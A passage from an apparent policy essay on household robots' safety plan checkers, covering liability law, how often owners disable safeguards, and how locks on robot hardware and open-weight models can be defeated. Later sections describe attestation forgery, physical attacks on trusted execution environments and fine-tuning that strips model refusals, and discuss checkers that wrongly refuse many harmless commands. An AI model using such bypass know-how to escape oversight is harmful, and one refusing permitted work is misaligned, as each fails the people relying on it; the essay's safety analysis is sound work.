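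| EU law | Main date | Does it reach a private owner who deletes the rule at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | In national law by 9 December 2026 | Probably not, because the owner isn't acting commercially |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | No, if the owner modifies their own robot for their own use |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 for most duties | No, unless the owner supplies the modified robot to others |
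| AI Act | New machinery rules due by 2 August 2028 | No, because purely personal use is exempt |

Retraining the robot's open model at home wouldn't change this. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change takes at least about a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a large model, that is far more than any household could supply.

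The owner can still be liable under ordinary national law, which in most countries requires people to pay for injuries they cause through carelessness. EU countries may also make their own rules on how people use machinery. But the EU has no general rule against private owners tampering with the plan checker, so lawmakers would have to write one if they wanted to regulate the people who remove checks.

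### Punishing the removal itself

The United States has had such a rule for cars since 1990, when Congress extended the Clean Air Act's ban on knowingly removing or disabling emissions controls to cover ordinary owners. The original maximum fine was $2,500 for an individual and $25,000 per vehicle for a maker or dealer, and the government has since raised both for inflation. The Act also bans selling parts whose main purpose is to defeat the controls. Authorities don't have to prove that the exhaust made anyone ill.

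American law on vehicle safety equipment is much more lenient. Makers, dealers and repair businesses may not knowingly disable equipment that federal safety standards require, but the ban doesn't cover private owners. For example, a garage generally needs permission to install an airbag shutoff switch, but an owner who disconnects the airbag at home doesn't break that federal law. The EU's Machinery Regulation similarly distinguishes between businesses and private users. Exempting owners works fairly well for cars because few drivers can disable the equipment themselves, but robot owners can simply download a modification someone else made.

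E-bikes are a closer comparison, because owners often modify them with a cheap device or an app. In the EU, an ordinary e-bike must stop assisting the rider at 25 kilometres per hour. If the owner removes that limit, the bike legally becomes a moped or motorcycle, which needs approval, registration and insurance. France went further in 2019 and made altering the limiter a crime, with a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a €30,000 fine.

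A similar law could forbid owners to disable a robot's plan checker, or require them to register and insure the robot if they did. But the Clean Air Act protects equipment that other rules already require, and no American law requires a household robot to have a plan checker, so the ban would not cover robots without one. The law would also be hard to enforce. Police can stop a fast e-bike in the street, and some American states test cars' emissions when owners renew their registration, but nobody inspects robots in private homes. The authorities would usually learn that an owner had disabled the checker only after someone was injured.

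A ban on selling removal tools would be easier to enforce, but it could harm open robotics. A program that lets an owner install a different checker is useful for research and repair, but it can also install a checker with no rules. Under the Clean Air Act, whether a part can be sold depends on its main purpose, which would be hard to establish for general-purpose software.

### DJI stops blocking flights

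For years, the drone maker DJI used software to stop most customers from flying in places such as airports unless they obtained an unlock. In January 2025 it replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, after making a similar change in several European countries. DJI argued that the operator is responsible for obeying the rules, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, had never required the blocks.

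Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the decision. He argued that automatic blocks had contributed a lot to aviation safety, especially by stopping pilots who didn't know the rules. This is a good argument for keeping a plan checker on by default, even if the owner can turn it off, because many people who would never deliberately ignore a warning might still do something dangerous without knowing it.

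Four days before DJI's announcement, one of its drones hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles and damaged a wing. The drone operator's lawyers said he had relied on the drone's blocking feature, which had failed. He pleaded guilty, agreed to pay at least $65,169 and later received a short prison sentence. Nobody was injured, and the operator, who had co-founded a successful video game studio, could afford to pay.

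The United States also has a system for identifying the person responsible for a drone. Owners generally have to register all but the lightest recreational drones, and most registered drones must broadcast an identification signal in flight. Household robots have no comparable system. DJI could shift responsibility to its customers partly because the FAA had already set up ways to identify them.

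### Contract terms and the pledge against weapons

Makers can also tell customers not to interfere with the software. AgiBot's *Boundaries & Disclaimer for Secondary Development* sets out terms for developers who program its X2 humanoid. They may add functions, preferably as separate programs, but may not change the operating system or run their own software on the computer that controls movement. Some of the terms are clearly meant for safety. For example, starting many programs at once while the robot is standing can overload its internal communications and make it fall. If a developer breaks the terms, AgiBot won't provide support or warranty coverage for any hardware or software damage that results.

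UBTECH's *Precautions* for a research and education humanoid forbids unauthorised modification and repair. If an owner's own repairs prevent the company from servicing the robot, the owner loses after-sales support and bears the resulting responsibility.

The risk of losing a warranty may discourage someone with an expensive new humanoid from removing a safety check, but it matters little once the warranty has expired. Warranty terms are agreements with the customer, so they don't take away an injured visitor's rights. Under the EU's product liability rules, a maker can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the victim. In New York, a clear instruction not to remove the check could still help the maker by showing that it had warned the owner.

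In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published a joint pledge not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They promised to review customers' intended uses when possible and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They also asked governments to work with them to prevent misuse.

The pledge binds only the companies that signed it. In 2024 an American firm began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back, apparently built on Unitree's Go1. The year before, Massachusetts legislators had introduced a bill to ban making, selling or using robots with weapons mounted on them, with exceptions such as military work. Boston Dynamics and the American Civil Liberties Union supported the bill, but it did not become law that session. In 2018 Congress banned people from flying a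 drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the FAA authorised it, with a fine of up to $25,000.

A ban on mounted weapons is much easier to apply than a ban on deleting a safety rule, because a weapon such as a flamethrower is visible. But a weapons ban wouldn't affect the kitchen robot, which can injure a child with a pot.

### Owners who can't pay

The farmer's 30% share of Jessica Bowers' award came to about $2.6 million. He settled during the trial, so he may have paid a different amount, but few households could pay that much.

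This weakens the incentive to be careful. Calo cites a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 to decide whether someone has been negligent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. If B is less than the expected loss, P times L, a careful person would take the precaution.

Suppose the hot-liquids rule means the owner has to carry the pot, which takes two minutes every evening. Over a year that is about 12 hours, or $243 if the owner values an hour at $20. Suppose too that deleting the rule creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a scald that costs $5 million. The expected loss is $500 a year, more than the $243 saved, so deleting the rule is negligent. But if the owner has only $100,000 to lose, the expected cost to the owner is $10 a year, far less than $243. The economist Steven Shavell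 analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem".

Nobody has measured the real annual risk, but if it were 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be $50, and deleting the rule wouldn't be negligent under the formula. The visitor's family might then get nothing from the owner, even after a serious injury.

The owner's own child is in an even weaker position. American home insurance usually excludes injuries to members of the household, and suing a parent can be difficult. In *Zikely v. Zikely* (1984), the New York Court of Appeals rejected a claim for a child who was badly burned after his mother ran a hot bath and left the room, because New York doesn't allow children to sue their parents for poor supervision. A court might treat deleting a safety rule differently. If it didn't, the maker would avoid liability under *Robinson*, the parent would avoid it under *Zikely*, and the child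 would receive nothing. Most parents, however, have much stronger reasons than the threat of a lawsuit to protect their children from burns.

### Insurance and proof

Compulsory insurance would deal with part of this problem, as it does for cars. Calo suggests basing the amount of cover on the robot's strength, mobility and autonomy, on what the owner plans to do with it, and on whether children live in the house. A small entertainment robot might need little or no cover. The family with the kitchen robot would need a policy that covers the people who live there.

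Calo recognises that an owner could buy cheap cover for a harmless robot and later add dangerous hardware or software. Remote attestation would help, because the robot could send the insurer a signed list of its software each month, and the premium could rise if the owner had deleted the hot-liquids rule. This would charge the owner for the deletion before anyone got hurt, and the insurer wouldn't need video of the kitchen. If the owner stopped the reports, the insurer could still be required to pay the victim, and could then recover the money from the owner.

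The victim also has to prove what the robot was running at the time of the accident. In the digger case, the farmer had thrown away the broken shield, so the companies couldn't examine it, and he fitted a new one the following year. But he admitted what he had done, and everyone could see that the shield had been missing. An owner who deleted a rule could put it back within minutes, before anyone thought to check.

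EUbusiness reports that the new product liability rules let injured people ask a court for relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds. That helps if the robot sends its logs to the maker, but much less if it is an independent open robot whose only log is on the owner's computer. Holding the owner responsible requires a log that the owner can't edit, kept on protected hardware. Such a log restricts the owner far less than a lock on the checker would, because the owner can still change every rule, but it means the robot can't be completely open.

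### What compensation can't do

Compensation can pay for skin grafts, an artificial arm or a carer, but it can't undo the injury. It also tends to arrive late. Jessica Bowers lost her arm in October 2004, the trial was in 2011, and the last appeal ended in April 2014. If a similar case took as long, a child scalded at two could be in secondary school before it ended.

Liability is more useful where it changes behaviour before harm occurs. It probably does this for companies, which have lawyers, insurers and assets to protect, although economists disagree about how much product liability improves safety. A tired parent who deletes a rule is unlikely to be thinking about negligence law. That parent might be influenced more by a higher insurance premium, a warning when deleting the rule, or a small fine that authorities reliably collect than by the remote chance of a multimillion-dollar claim.

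## How many owners would disable a check, and why?

If nearly every owner leaves a plan checker alone, makers can protect most families just by switching it on at the factory, which makes owner control much easier to accept. But if a third of owners disable it, the case for a lock is much stronger, because bystanders need protection that the owner can't delete.

Nobody seems to have published a survey asking robot owners whether they have disabled a safety check, and most owners have no plan checker to disable. The available evidence is about factory machines, diesel trucks, e-bikes and cars.

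### Guards on factory machines

The best-known figure comes from a study of German metalworking between 2003 and 2005, in which researchers for Germany's statutory accident insurers examined how often people bypass protective devices such as fences, covers and interlocks (switches that stop a machine when somebody opens its guard). *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports assessments from about 1,000 safety experts, who thought on average that people had bypassed about 37% of the devices. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) divides this into 14% bypassed permanently and 23% temporarily.

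These percentages are estimates from experience, not counts made in factories. Inspectors may remember the worst workplaces best. Safety specialists employed by the companies gave a lower figure, just under a third, but they have some reason to think well of their employers. About a third of the questionnaire respondents were other staff and managers on training courses rather than safety specialists.

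Later summaries report the 37% figure less carefully. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012), from a German body that works on safety standards, presents it as shown by the study. A press release from DGUV, the accident insurers' umbrella organisation, applies it to machines instead of protective devices.

The insurers ran another survey between 2020 and 2022 and published the results in February 2024. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, the 839 respondents estimated that 27.2% of machines had a bypassed safeguard, 10% of them permanently and 17.2% temporarily. In wood and metal processing, the estimate was 39.6%. These numbers don't show whether bypassing has become less common, because the new survey covered machines and the old one covered devices. A machine with five guards counts as bypassed even if only one of them is. Most respondents (57.3%) thought the problem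 had shrunk over the previous ten years, but the insurers recruited them partly through trade fairs and social media, so they may not be typical.

A British study of computer-controlled machine tools, *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, found that managers, supervisors and operators all regarded bypassing interlocks as the norm, but it gives no percentage. The sample was small, and the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator that commissioned the study, warns that the findings may not apply to the rest of the industry.

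### Why workers do it

The German researchers also examined 202 cases in which inspectors had found a bypassed device or someone had pointed one out. The benefits operators named most often were faster work and a better view of what the machine was doing. Nearly a third of the operators regarded the guard as harassment, and only about 3% saw bypassing it as a sporting challenge.

Lüken and colleagues found that some machines had operating modes that nobody could use without bypassing a safety device. When DGUV asked in the later survey which tasks most often led to bypassing, 63.3% of respondents chose finding and clearing faults, 52.1% chose setting up the machine, and 51.1% chose repairing it. People doing these jobs often need to watch a moving part closely, which a closed guard prevents.

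The British operators had similar complaints. Procter, in *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks*, lists scratched windows, workpieces too large for the guard to close, and experienced workers who trusted themselves to keep a safe distance. Some people told the researchers that the guards were mainly there so designers could claim to meet safety standards. Procter runs a company that makes guards, so he has a commercial interest in blaming bad ones. But the German insurers reached much the same conclusion, and Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, attributes most bypassing to faults in the design of the machine's protection.

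The best evidence that workers bypass safeguards because they get in the way comes from comparing types of safeguard. In the DGUV survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people often or permanently bypassed movable guards. Only 14.9% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which don't interfere with work until someone reaches into the danger zone. The two figures should be much closer if workers simply disliked safety equipment.

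Workers also get used to the danger. On a scale from 1 to 6, inspectors rated the hazard from the bypassed devices at 4.2 on average, while the operators rated it at 2.5. An operator who has reached past where a guard should be a thousand times without injury has a lot of misleading evidence that it's safe. The owner in the kitchen has similar evidence after forty refusals without a scald.

### Trucks, e-bikes and cars

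The figure for American diesel pickup trucks has a firmer basis, because it comes from sales records. The Environmental Protection Agency analysed the records of 26 companies that sold products for defeating emissions controls (*Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks*, 2020). It counted each sale of such software as one truck, since sellers normally restrict a copy to a single vehicle. By that count, owners tampered with more than 550,000 trucks in about a decade, despite a federal ban. That was roughly 15% of the trucks originally certified with the controls.

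This figure covers only companies that investigators had looked into, and only trucks whose owners had the controls completely removed or disabled. The agency warns that it isn't an estimate of how common tampering is. Seth Gerhart, an analyst at the EPA's internal watchdog, says in the Office of Inspector General's *Report Overview with Seth Gerhart* (2023) that "no one really knows" the true extent. He cites one staff member's estimate that it could be as high as 40% of all diesel trucks.

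Estimates for e-bikes differ by a factor of three or more. Velomotion (2023), a trade publication, reports that experts think owners have modified 5–10% of German e-bikes to go faster than the law allows. *How fast do pedelec and speed pedelec riders cycle*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, cites a German estimate of one in three but adds that hard figures are missing. Neither source explains the method behind its estimate. Germany has more than 11 million e-bikes, according to ZIV (2025), the German bicycle industry association, so the estimates range from about half a million modified bikes to nearly four million.

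Some sellers help disable safeguards. NL Times' *Chinese fatbikes sold with code to remove limits to maximum speed* (2024) reports that Dutch shops often help buyers remove the bikes' speed limit. In German factories, 21.3% of the DGUV respondents had seen a manufacturer's staff bypass a safeguard during installation or servicing. A robot dealer who wants fewer complaints about refusals would be similarly tempted to disable a check.

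Cars with automated steering usually check that the driver is paying attention, and some drivers use gadgets to fool the check. There doesn't seem to be a reliable estimate of how many do. The closest count is of lane-keeping systems, which drivers may legally switch off. In 2017 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reported on cars it had inspected when owners brought them to dealerships for servicing. About half had their lane-keeping systems switched off, while more than nine in ten had the system that warns of a crash ahead or brakes to prevent it switched on. Many drivers find lane warnings annoying because they sound during harmless manoeuvres, whereas crash warnings rarely sound.

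| Safeguard | Estimated share disabled | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Protective devices in German metalworking, 2006 | 37% | Experts' estimates |
| German machines in all sectors, 2020–2022 | 27.2% | Estimates by people working in or with companies |
| Emissions controls on US diesel pickups | 15%, possibly up to 40% | Sales records; one official's estimate for the higher figure |
| Speed limits on German e-bikes | 5–10%, or about a third | Experts' estimates, method not given |
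| Lane-keeping systems in US cars | About half | Inspection of cars at dealerships |

None of these figures transfers directly to a plan checker, but they are all too high to assume that owners will leave a safeguard alone just because it was on when they bought the machine. The lane-keeping figure also shows how many people will use an off switch if the maker provides one.

### How much a minority can matter

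A fairly small group of owners can cause most of the harm. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, the 15% of trucks without working controls produced about 75% of the emissions from all the diesel trucks. If a fraction f of owners disable a safeguard, and doing so multiplies the harm from each machine by k, their share of the total harm is:

share = fk ÷ (fk + 1 − f)

With f = 0.15, a value of about 17 for k gives the trucks' 75%.

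Nobody knows k for a plan checker, but tests of RoboGuard give a rough idea of the range. Based on its developers' results, k is about 40, but based on independent tests by Wang and colleagues, it is only about 2. If 15% of owners removed the checker, their robots would cause about 88% of the harm with k = 40, but only 26% with k = 2. Both tests used deliberately harmful instructions, so these figures are only illustrative for ordinary cooking. Still, the number of owners who remove a check matters much more if the check works well.

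### Three motives

Some owners open up a checker out of curiosity or to repair something, and don't object to its rules. Unless they have a legitimate way to do this, such as readable code and a maintenance mode in which the robot moves slowly, they will have a reason to break any lock. Procter similarly suggests that a factory machine could run with restricted performance while its guard is open. The robot should leave maintenance mode automatically, because people forget to turn it off. When German workers had bypassed a safety device for a special task, they left it bypassed during normal production in more than two-thirds of cases.

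Owners also disable checks because refusals annoy them, and the factory studies suggest that this motive is very common. The obvious remedy is a checker that refuses less often when nothing is wrong. Turning the check on by default also helps, since an owner who is only slightly annoyed may not bother to turn it off.

Truck and e-bike owners fit this group less well. EPA says they tamper to avoid the cost and time of maintenance, to get more power or better fuel economy, and to customise the vehicle. An e-bike rider who wants to go 40 kilometres per hour objects to the limit itself, so a better-designed limiter won't help. The people who unlocked Unitree's Go1 also wanted more from the machine than its maker allowed. If robot owners want their robots to work faster than is safe near people, reducing mistaken refusals won't satisfy them, and a speed limit built into the gears or a reliably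 enforced fine may be more effective.

A better maintenance mode or fewer refusals won't dissuade owners who intend to hurt someone. A lock or a weak arm might obstruct them, and the threat of prison might deter some. The surveys of factories and vehicles don't show how many such owners there are, though they are presumably a small minority. Many of them don't need a robot, because anyone who can carry a pot of boiling water can scald somebody with it. A strict lock is worth its drawbacks against them mainly where a modified robot could do something its owner couldn't do by hand, such as attack while the owner is somewhere else.

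### How wrong refusals add up

KAN recommends that designers first remove the reasons for bypassing a safeguard, then make bypassing harder, and finally detect it when it happens. The lock designs proposed for robots make bypassing harder and detect it, but mostly don't address the reasons for it.

Existing checkers give owners plenty of reason to disable them. In tests by Obi and colleagues, RoboGuard rejected 21 of 83 safe commands and 61 of 100 unsafe ones. Suppose a family gives its robot 20 commands a day, and one in a thousand is dangerous. At those rates, the family would see about five wrong refusals a day and a correct one about every 12 weeks.

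An owner who therefore assumed that any given refusal was a mistake would be right more than 99% of the time. Everyday requests may be easier to judge than the test commands, so the checker could wrongly reject a much smaller share of them. But even if it wrongly rejected only 1% of safe commands, the family would see about 16 wrong refusals for every correct one, because dangerous commands are so rare.

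The designer can therefore make each error less annoying as well as reduce the number of errors. A checker that sends the robot round the far side of the table, or has it wait by the stove until the child moves, works more like a light barrier than a closed guard. If dinner is only a minute late, the owner has little reason to disable the check.

The checker that is easiest to live with isn't necessarily the best, since one that approved every plan would never refuse a harmless one. Makers should therefore report how many dangerous plans their checker catches and how many harmless ones it rejects. If they can find out, they should also report how many owners still have it switched on after a year.

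### How far a kitchen resembles a factory

Like a machine operator, the kitchen owner repeats a task many times, loses time to a safeguard that is usually unnecessary, and rarely sees the accident it is meant to prevent. Bypassing a safeguard is also quick. It took about 12 minutes on average in the German cases, and deleting one line from a file of rules could take less.

A household also lacks most of the supervision found in a large factory. According to DGUV, respondents from companies with fewer than 50 employees estimated that 37.1% of machines had bypassed safeguards, compared with 23.1% for large companies. The estimate was 33% where managers tolerated bypassing and 22.9% where they didn't. At home, the person who wants the work done usually also decides whether to enforce the rules.

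But workers have pressures that most householders don't. An operator may fall behind on a production target and usually can't decide to stop using the machine, whereas a parent can carry the pot to the table instead of using the robot. Operators also mostly risk injuring themselves, while the robot's owner risks injuring a child. Many people who are careless about their own safety are very careful with their children, though they may be less careful about a visitor's child or a cleaner who comes when they are out.

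Skill is another difference, since a worker can see how a guard works but most parents have never edited a robot's software. Their inexperience may not protect the checker for long if other owners publish modified versions or the dealer offers to help.

The factory figures probably overstate how many families would permanently remove a checker that rarely bothered them, but they could easily understate how many would remove one that rejected a quarter of their harmless requests.

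### What would settle it

A survey of robot owners could give a first estimate of how many disable a check. The sample should come from sales records, because people on robotics forums are much more likely than other buyers to modify their machines. The questions should distinguish between owners who never had a check, switched one off for a while, removed it for good, or changed a single rule. If the true rate is about 15%, a random sample of about 550 owners would normally measure it to within 3 percentage points. But some owners won't admit to removing a check, especially if it was illegal, and others won't know that somebody else in the house has done it.

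With the owner's consent, robots could report the state of the checker. These reports would be more accurate than people's memories, but the owners most likely to remove a check are the most likely to refuse consent or disconnect the robot. Researchers would therefore also have to publish the number of robots that stop reporting.

A field trial would be the most useful. Researchers could lend identical robots to several hundred families and randomly assign each family a checker that wrongly refuses 1%, 5% or 25% of requests. Families could switch the checker off, but limits on force and speed would stay on. The trial would have to leave out boiling water and other serious hazards. The robot would record when someone switched the checker off, after which refusal, and whether they switched it back on. If almost everyone in the 1% group left it on, makers could protect most bystanders with a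 good default, but if many of them switched it off anyway, better design wouldn't be enough.

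## Can a lock hold against the person who owns the machine?

A plan checker that seldom refuses harmless requests would satisfy many owners. Some would still want to remove it, and a lock would have to stop them in their own homes. They have no deadline, and they usually have a legal right to open the case. They can also buy a second-hand robot to practise on, even if they ruin it. The maker can't redesign a chip it has already sold.

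The makers of many security products publish a threat model, which describes the attackers a product should stop, and it often leaves out anyone who can open the machine. A robot maker could therefore build a lock entirely from parts that work as promised and still have no supplier's assurance that it will hold against the owner.

Locks on game consoles have a long record, and cars and servers offer useful cases, but locks on household robots have no long record.

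### Consoles and cars

A console maker sells people a computer and then tries to stop them running software it hasn't approved. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk about his work at Microsoft, Chen (2019) said console makers had been trying to prevent piracy since the first Atari and hackers had beaten every earlier console. Hackers beat some, including Sony's PSP, while they were still on sale, according to Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived, Xbox One Receives Its First Major Hack* (2026).

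Microsoft designed the Xbox One, released in 2013, on the assumption that customers would open it. Chen's team and AMD built a custom chip that treated all data from storage, and even from the console's own memory, as untrusted. The lock held for more than 12 years, until the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented what TechSpot calls the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. Microsoft can't block the attack with an update, but TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that it works only on the original model and is too complex for widespread use.

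Twelve years may be longer than most household robots last, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to lock a plan checker. But Microsoft could spread the cost of a custom chip over tens of millions of consoles. Hackers may also have had less reason to attack this console. A commenter in the online discussion *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* points out that anyone could register as a developer and run home-made programs, and recalls a Microsoft developer describing this as a deliberate deterrent. The comment is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a maintenance mode would satisfy curious robot owners.

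Tesla's lock did less well. In 2023 researchers from the Technical University of Berlin and an independent colleague announced that they could run any software on the media computer of recent Teslas. The lock protected features Tesla sells separately, such as heated rear seats and, on some cars, faster acceleration, according to HotHardware's *AMD Chip Flaw Allows Free Tesla Paid Car Features And It's Unpatchable*. The researchers needed access to the car's electronics and some engineering knowledge, but Notebookcheck reports that they needed only off-the-shelf equipment. They claimed no update could repair the flaw, as Stumpf (2023) reports in *Tesla Hackers Find ‘Unpatchable’ Jailbreak to Unlock Paid Features for Free*.

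A robot maker would probably be in Tesla's position, not Microsoft's. Tesla relied on the security processor built into an AMD chip, and the researchers used a known weakness in AMD's chips. A company that buys a common chip saves a lot of money but also gets any weakness that somebody has found in that chip while studying another product.

### Physical attacks on protected processors

The locked design relies on a trusted execution environment to protect the plan checker from the robot's administrator. In 2025 university researchers published three physical attacks that defeated such environments on server processors. One, Battering RAM, needed less than $50 of equipment, according to Red Hot Cyber. Battering RAM and WireTap affected only systems with an older type of memory. TEE.fail, published in October, also worked on the newest Intel and AMD processors, as SecurityWeek reports, and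 undermined protections on Nvidia's AI processors.

The equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025). *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description that says the attack takes three minutes, while the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says about 15. The attacker also needs control of the operating system. Getting it would be a serious obstacle for a thief, but a robot's owner has that control from the first day.

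These attacks also undermine remote attestation. The forum post describes a forged report that listed nonsensical software and still passed Intel's check at the highest level of trust. If a robot's chip had the same weakness, the owner could delete the rule about hot liquids and still send a visitor's phone a forged report that passes the check.

Intel and AMD replied that these physical attacks are outside the scope of what their products protect against. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the finding doesn't change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason AMD plans no fix. Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses from Nvidia, AMD* (2025)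 adds that Intel, AMD and Nvidia don't make this exclusion prominent.

The exclusion is easier to defend in a data centre, where guards and locked doors keep most people away from the machines. Flashbots, which uses these processors in a cryptocurrency network, said the attacks didn't change its security model, because it already restricts who operates the machines. A robot maker can't restrict access in this way, because its customers operate the robots.

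Chip makers sometimes fix attacks that fall outside their threat models, but a robot maker can't count on it. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD announced fixes in December 2025 for a different attack that needed physical access, while noting that its threat model didn't require it to.

This evidence comes from expensive server processors, so the prices and times don't transfer to the chip in a robot. But there is little reason to expect an ordinary robot chip to resist attack better. The Xbox One did much better, probably in large part because its designers treated the customer as an attacker from the start.

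| Lock | What it protected | How long it held | What it took to defeat | Can an update repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Xbox One | Games and Microsoft's control of the software | Over 12 years | Rare expertise and access to the hardware | No |
| Tesla media computer | Paid features | Until 2023 | Off-the-shelf equipment, some engineering knowledge | No, according to the researchers |
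| Server processors with older memory | Customers' programs and data | Until 2025 | Under $50 for Battering RAM | No fix planned |
| Server processors with newer memory | Customers' programs and data | Until 2025 | Under $1,000 | No fix planned |

### A break that everybody can copy

The risk to bystanders depends more on how many owners can break the lock than on whether anyone can. An owner who has to open the robot, buy equipment and learn to use it unlocks only one machine, but a software-only break can spread as a download, as the Go1 unlock did.

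Trusted execution environments can fail like this too. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes a 2026 attack that needed no physical access, worked every time and could forge attestation reports. The researchers were concerned about a dishonest cloud company, which has much the same control over its servers as an owner has over a robot.

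A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose a maker has sold 100,000 robots, and 15% of the owners want the plan checker gone, which was the share of American diesel pickups without working emissions controls. The share of unlocked robots is then:

u = w × s

Here w is the share of owners who want to remove the check, and s is the share of those who manage it. If each owner needs tools and training, suppose only 2% of the 15,000 manage it. If they can simply download the break, suppose 80% do. In an intermediate case, each of the 300 skilled owners unlocks 20 more robots for other people.

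The last two columns use the formula applied to the trucks' emissions, again assuming that a robot without its check does either 40 times or twice as much harm as a robot with it.

| Kind of break | Robots unlocked | Share of all robots | Their share of the harm, if ×40 | Their share of the harm, if ×2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each owner needs tools | 300 | 0.3% | 11% | 0.6% |
| Skilled owners unlock robots for others | 6,300 | 6.3% | 73% | 12% |
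| Everyone can download it | 12,000 | 12% | 85% | 21% |

The 2%, the 80% and the 20 customers are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. But the middle row is realistic. Console hackers developed modchips, which IGI Global defines as devices soldered into a console, usually to disable its copy protection. With a modchip, a local repair shop can defeat a lock that was difficult to break. If a robot dealer offered a similar service to end complaints about refusals, the need for special equipment would protect far fewer people.

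Designers can make a break harder to copy by giving each robot different secrets. If the checker and the motor drive used the same key in every robot, one owner with the right equipment could extract it and publish it, and other owners could then use it without that equipment. If each robot had its own key, the published key would work on only one robot. Microsoft applied a related idea to versions of the Xbox One's software. Breaking one version didn't let anyone run or decrypt later ones, according to the conference abstract in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026).

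If a visitor's phone accepts an attestation report from any genuine chip, thousands of unlocked robots could pass the check with a key taken from a single chip. The maker could cancel that key after noticing that too many robots were using it, but the phone would have to go online to check whether the key had been cancelled.

An update can fix many of the software flaws that let owners break a lock. It will reach new robots and owners who never wanted to break the lock, but an owner who has just removed the refusals has a strong reason to decline it. Flaws in the chip's permanent start-up code are worse for the maker, because it can fix them only in new hardware.

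### Replacing the electronics

An owner can also replace the parts that contain the lock instead of breaking it. If the motor drives require a permit, the owner has to replace them as well as the computer, but no lock then remains.

How much work this takes depends on the robot. Suppose each replacement drive costs $100 and takes two hours to fit and adjust. Refitting a six-joint arm would then cost $600 and take 12 hours, while refitting a 25-joint humanoid would cost $2,500, take 50 hours, and require new balance software. Few people would do that to a humanoid just because they were tired of refusals. The arm's owner would find it easier to buy an unlocked arm.

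Makers can discourage replacement by pairing parts, which means that each part carries a digital identity and works only with parts whose identities it can verify. A robot could, for example, be designed not to start if one of its drives had no valid identity. But a motor is mostly copper and magnets and contains nothing that could stop it from running with unpaired parts. Pairing therefore can't stop an owner from replacing all the drives, the battery electronics and the computer, which would amount to building a new robot around the old motors.

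If makers tie each part to one robot by serial number, a practice called pairing, repairers would pay for it every time they replaced a part. There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of this cost for robots, but suppose a new drive costs $150 and one from a scrapped robot costs $40. If the maker pairs drives and won't approve used ones, every such repair costs an extra $110. If the maker goes out of business, nobody can approve any drive, used or new.

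A robot can be safe without being tied to particular drives. It only needs to check that a drive has a working lock, so it could accept any drive with a certificate confirming that. A repairer could then use drives from scrapped robots without asking anyone. Other companies could make compatible drives too, if an independent body tested and certified them. This would protect the child in the kitchen about as well as matching serial numbers would, and it would make it harder for the maker to use safety as an excuse for selling expensive parts.

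### Locks inside the model

Developers could try to make the AI model resist change instead of locking the hardware. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model by showing it new examples and adjusting its parameters a little at each step. A few steps are often enough to remove the refusals its developers trained into it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) concludes that there are few ways to defend such models and many ways to undo their safeguards, partly because users run the models themselves and can bypass any filters around them.

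Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a training method called TAR. They first give the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusing harmful requests. Then they repeatedly simulate an attacker who retrains the model, measure how unsafe the result is, and adjust the original parameters so that the same attack would achieve less. Simplified, the training looks for parameters θ that minimise:

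λ₁ × (average harm after an attack on θ) + λ₂ × (loss of ordinary ability)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal matters. Without the second term, the method could ruin the model, because a model that produces gibberish is very hard to misuse.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that the results of this training depended heavily on how they measured harm. When they rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible, it learned to disrupt the first few steps of retraining, and the attacker soon recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they got better results by training the model so that, after an attack, it would be as uncertain as possible about the next word. They tested the finished models against up to 26 kinds of attack and reported resistance to hundreds of steps of retraining.

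Later tests were much less favourable. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes repeat experiments in which changes as small as a different random seed overturned the conclusions about TAR. It also points out that the attacker decides how long to continue, and someone who can run 100 steps can nearly always run 1,000.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. It scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests after retraining, and counted only attacks that reduced the model's ability by no more than a tenth. All 21 models scored above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score for one Llama model by 0.12, but even before any attack, the TAR version scored about 0.18 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. About 0.08 of that drop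 came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

### Leaving knowledge out

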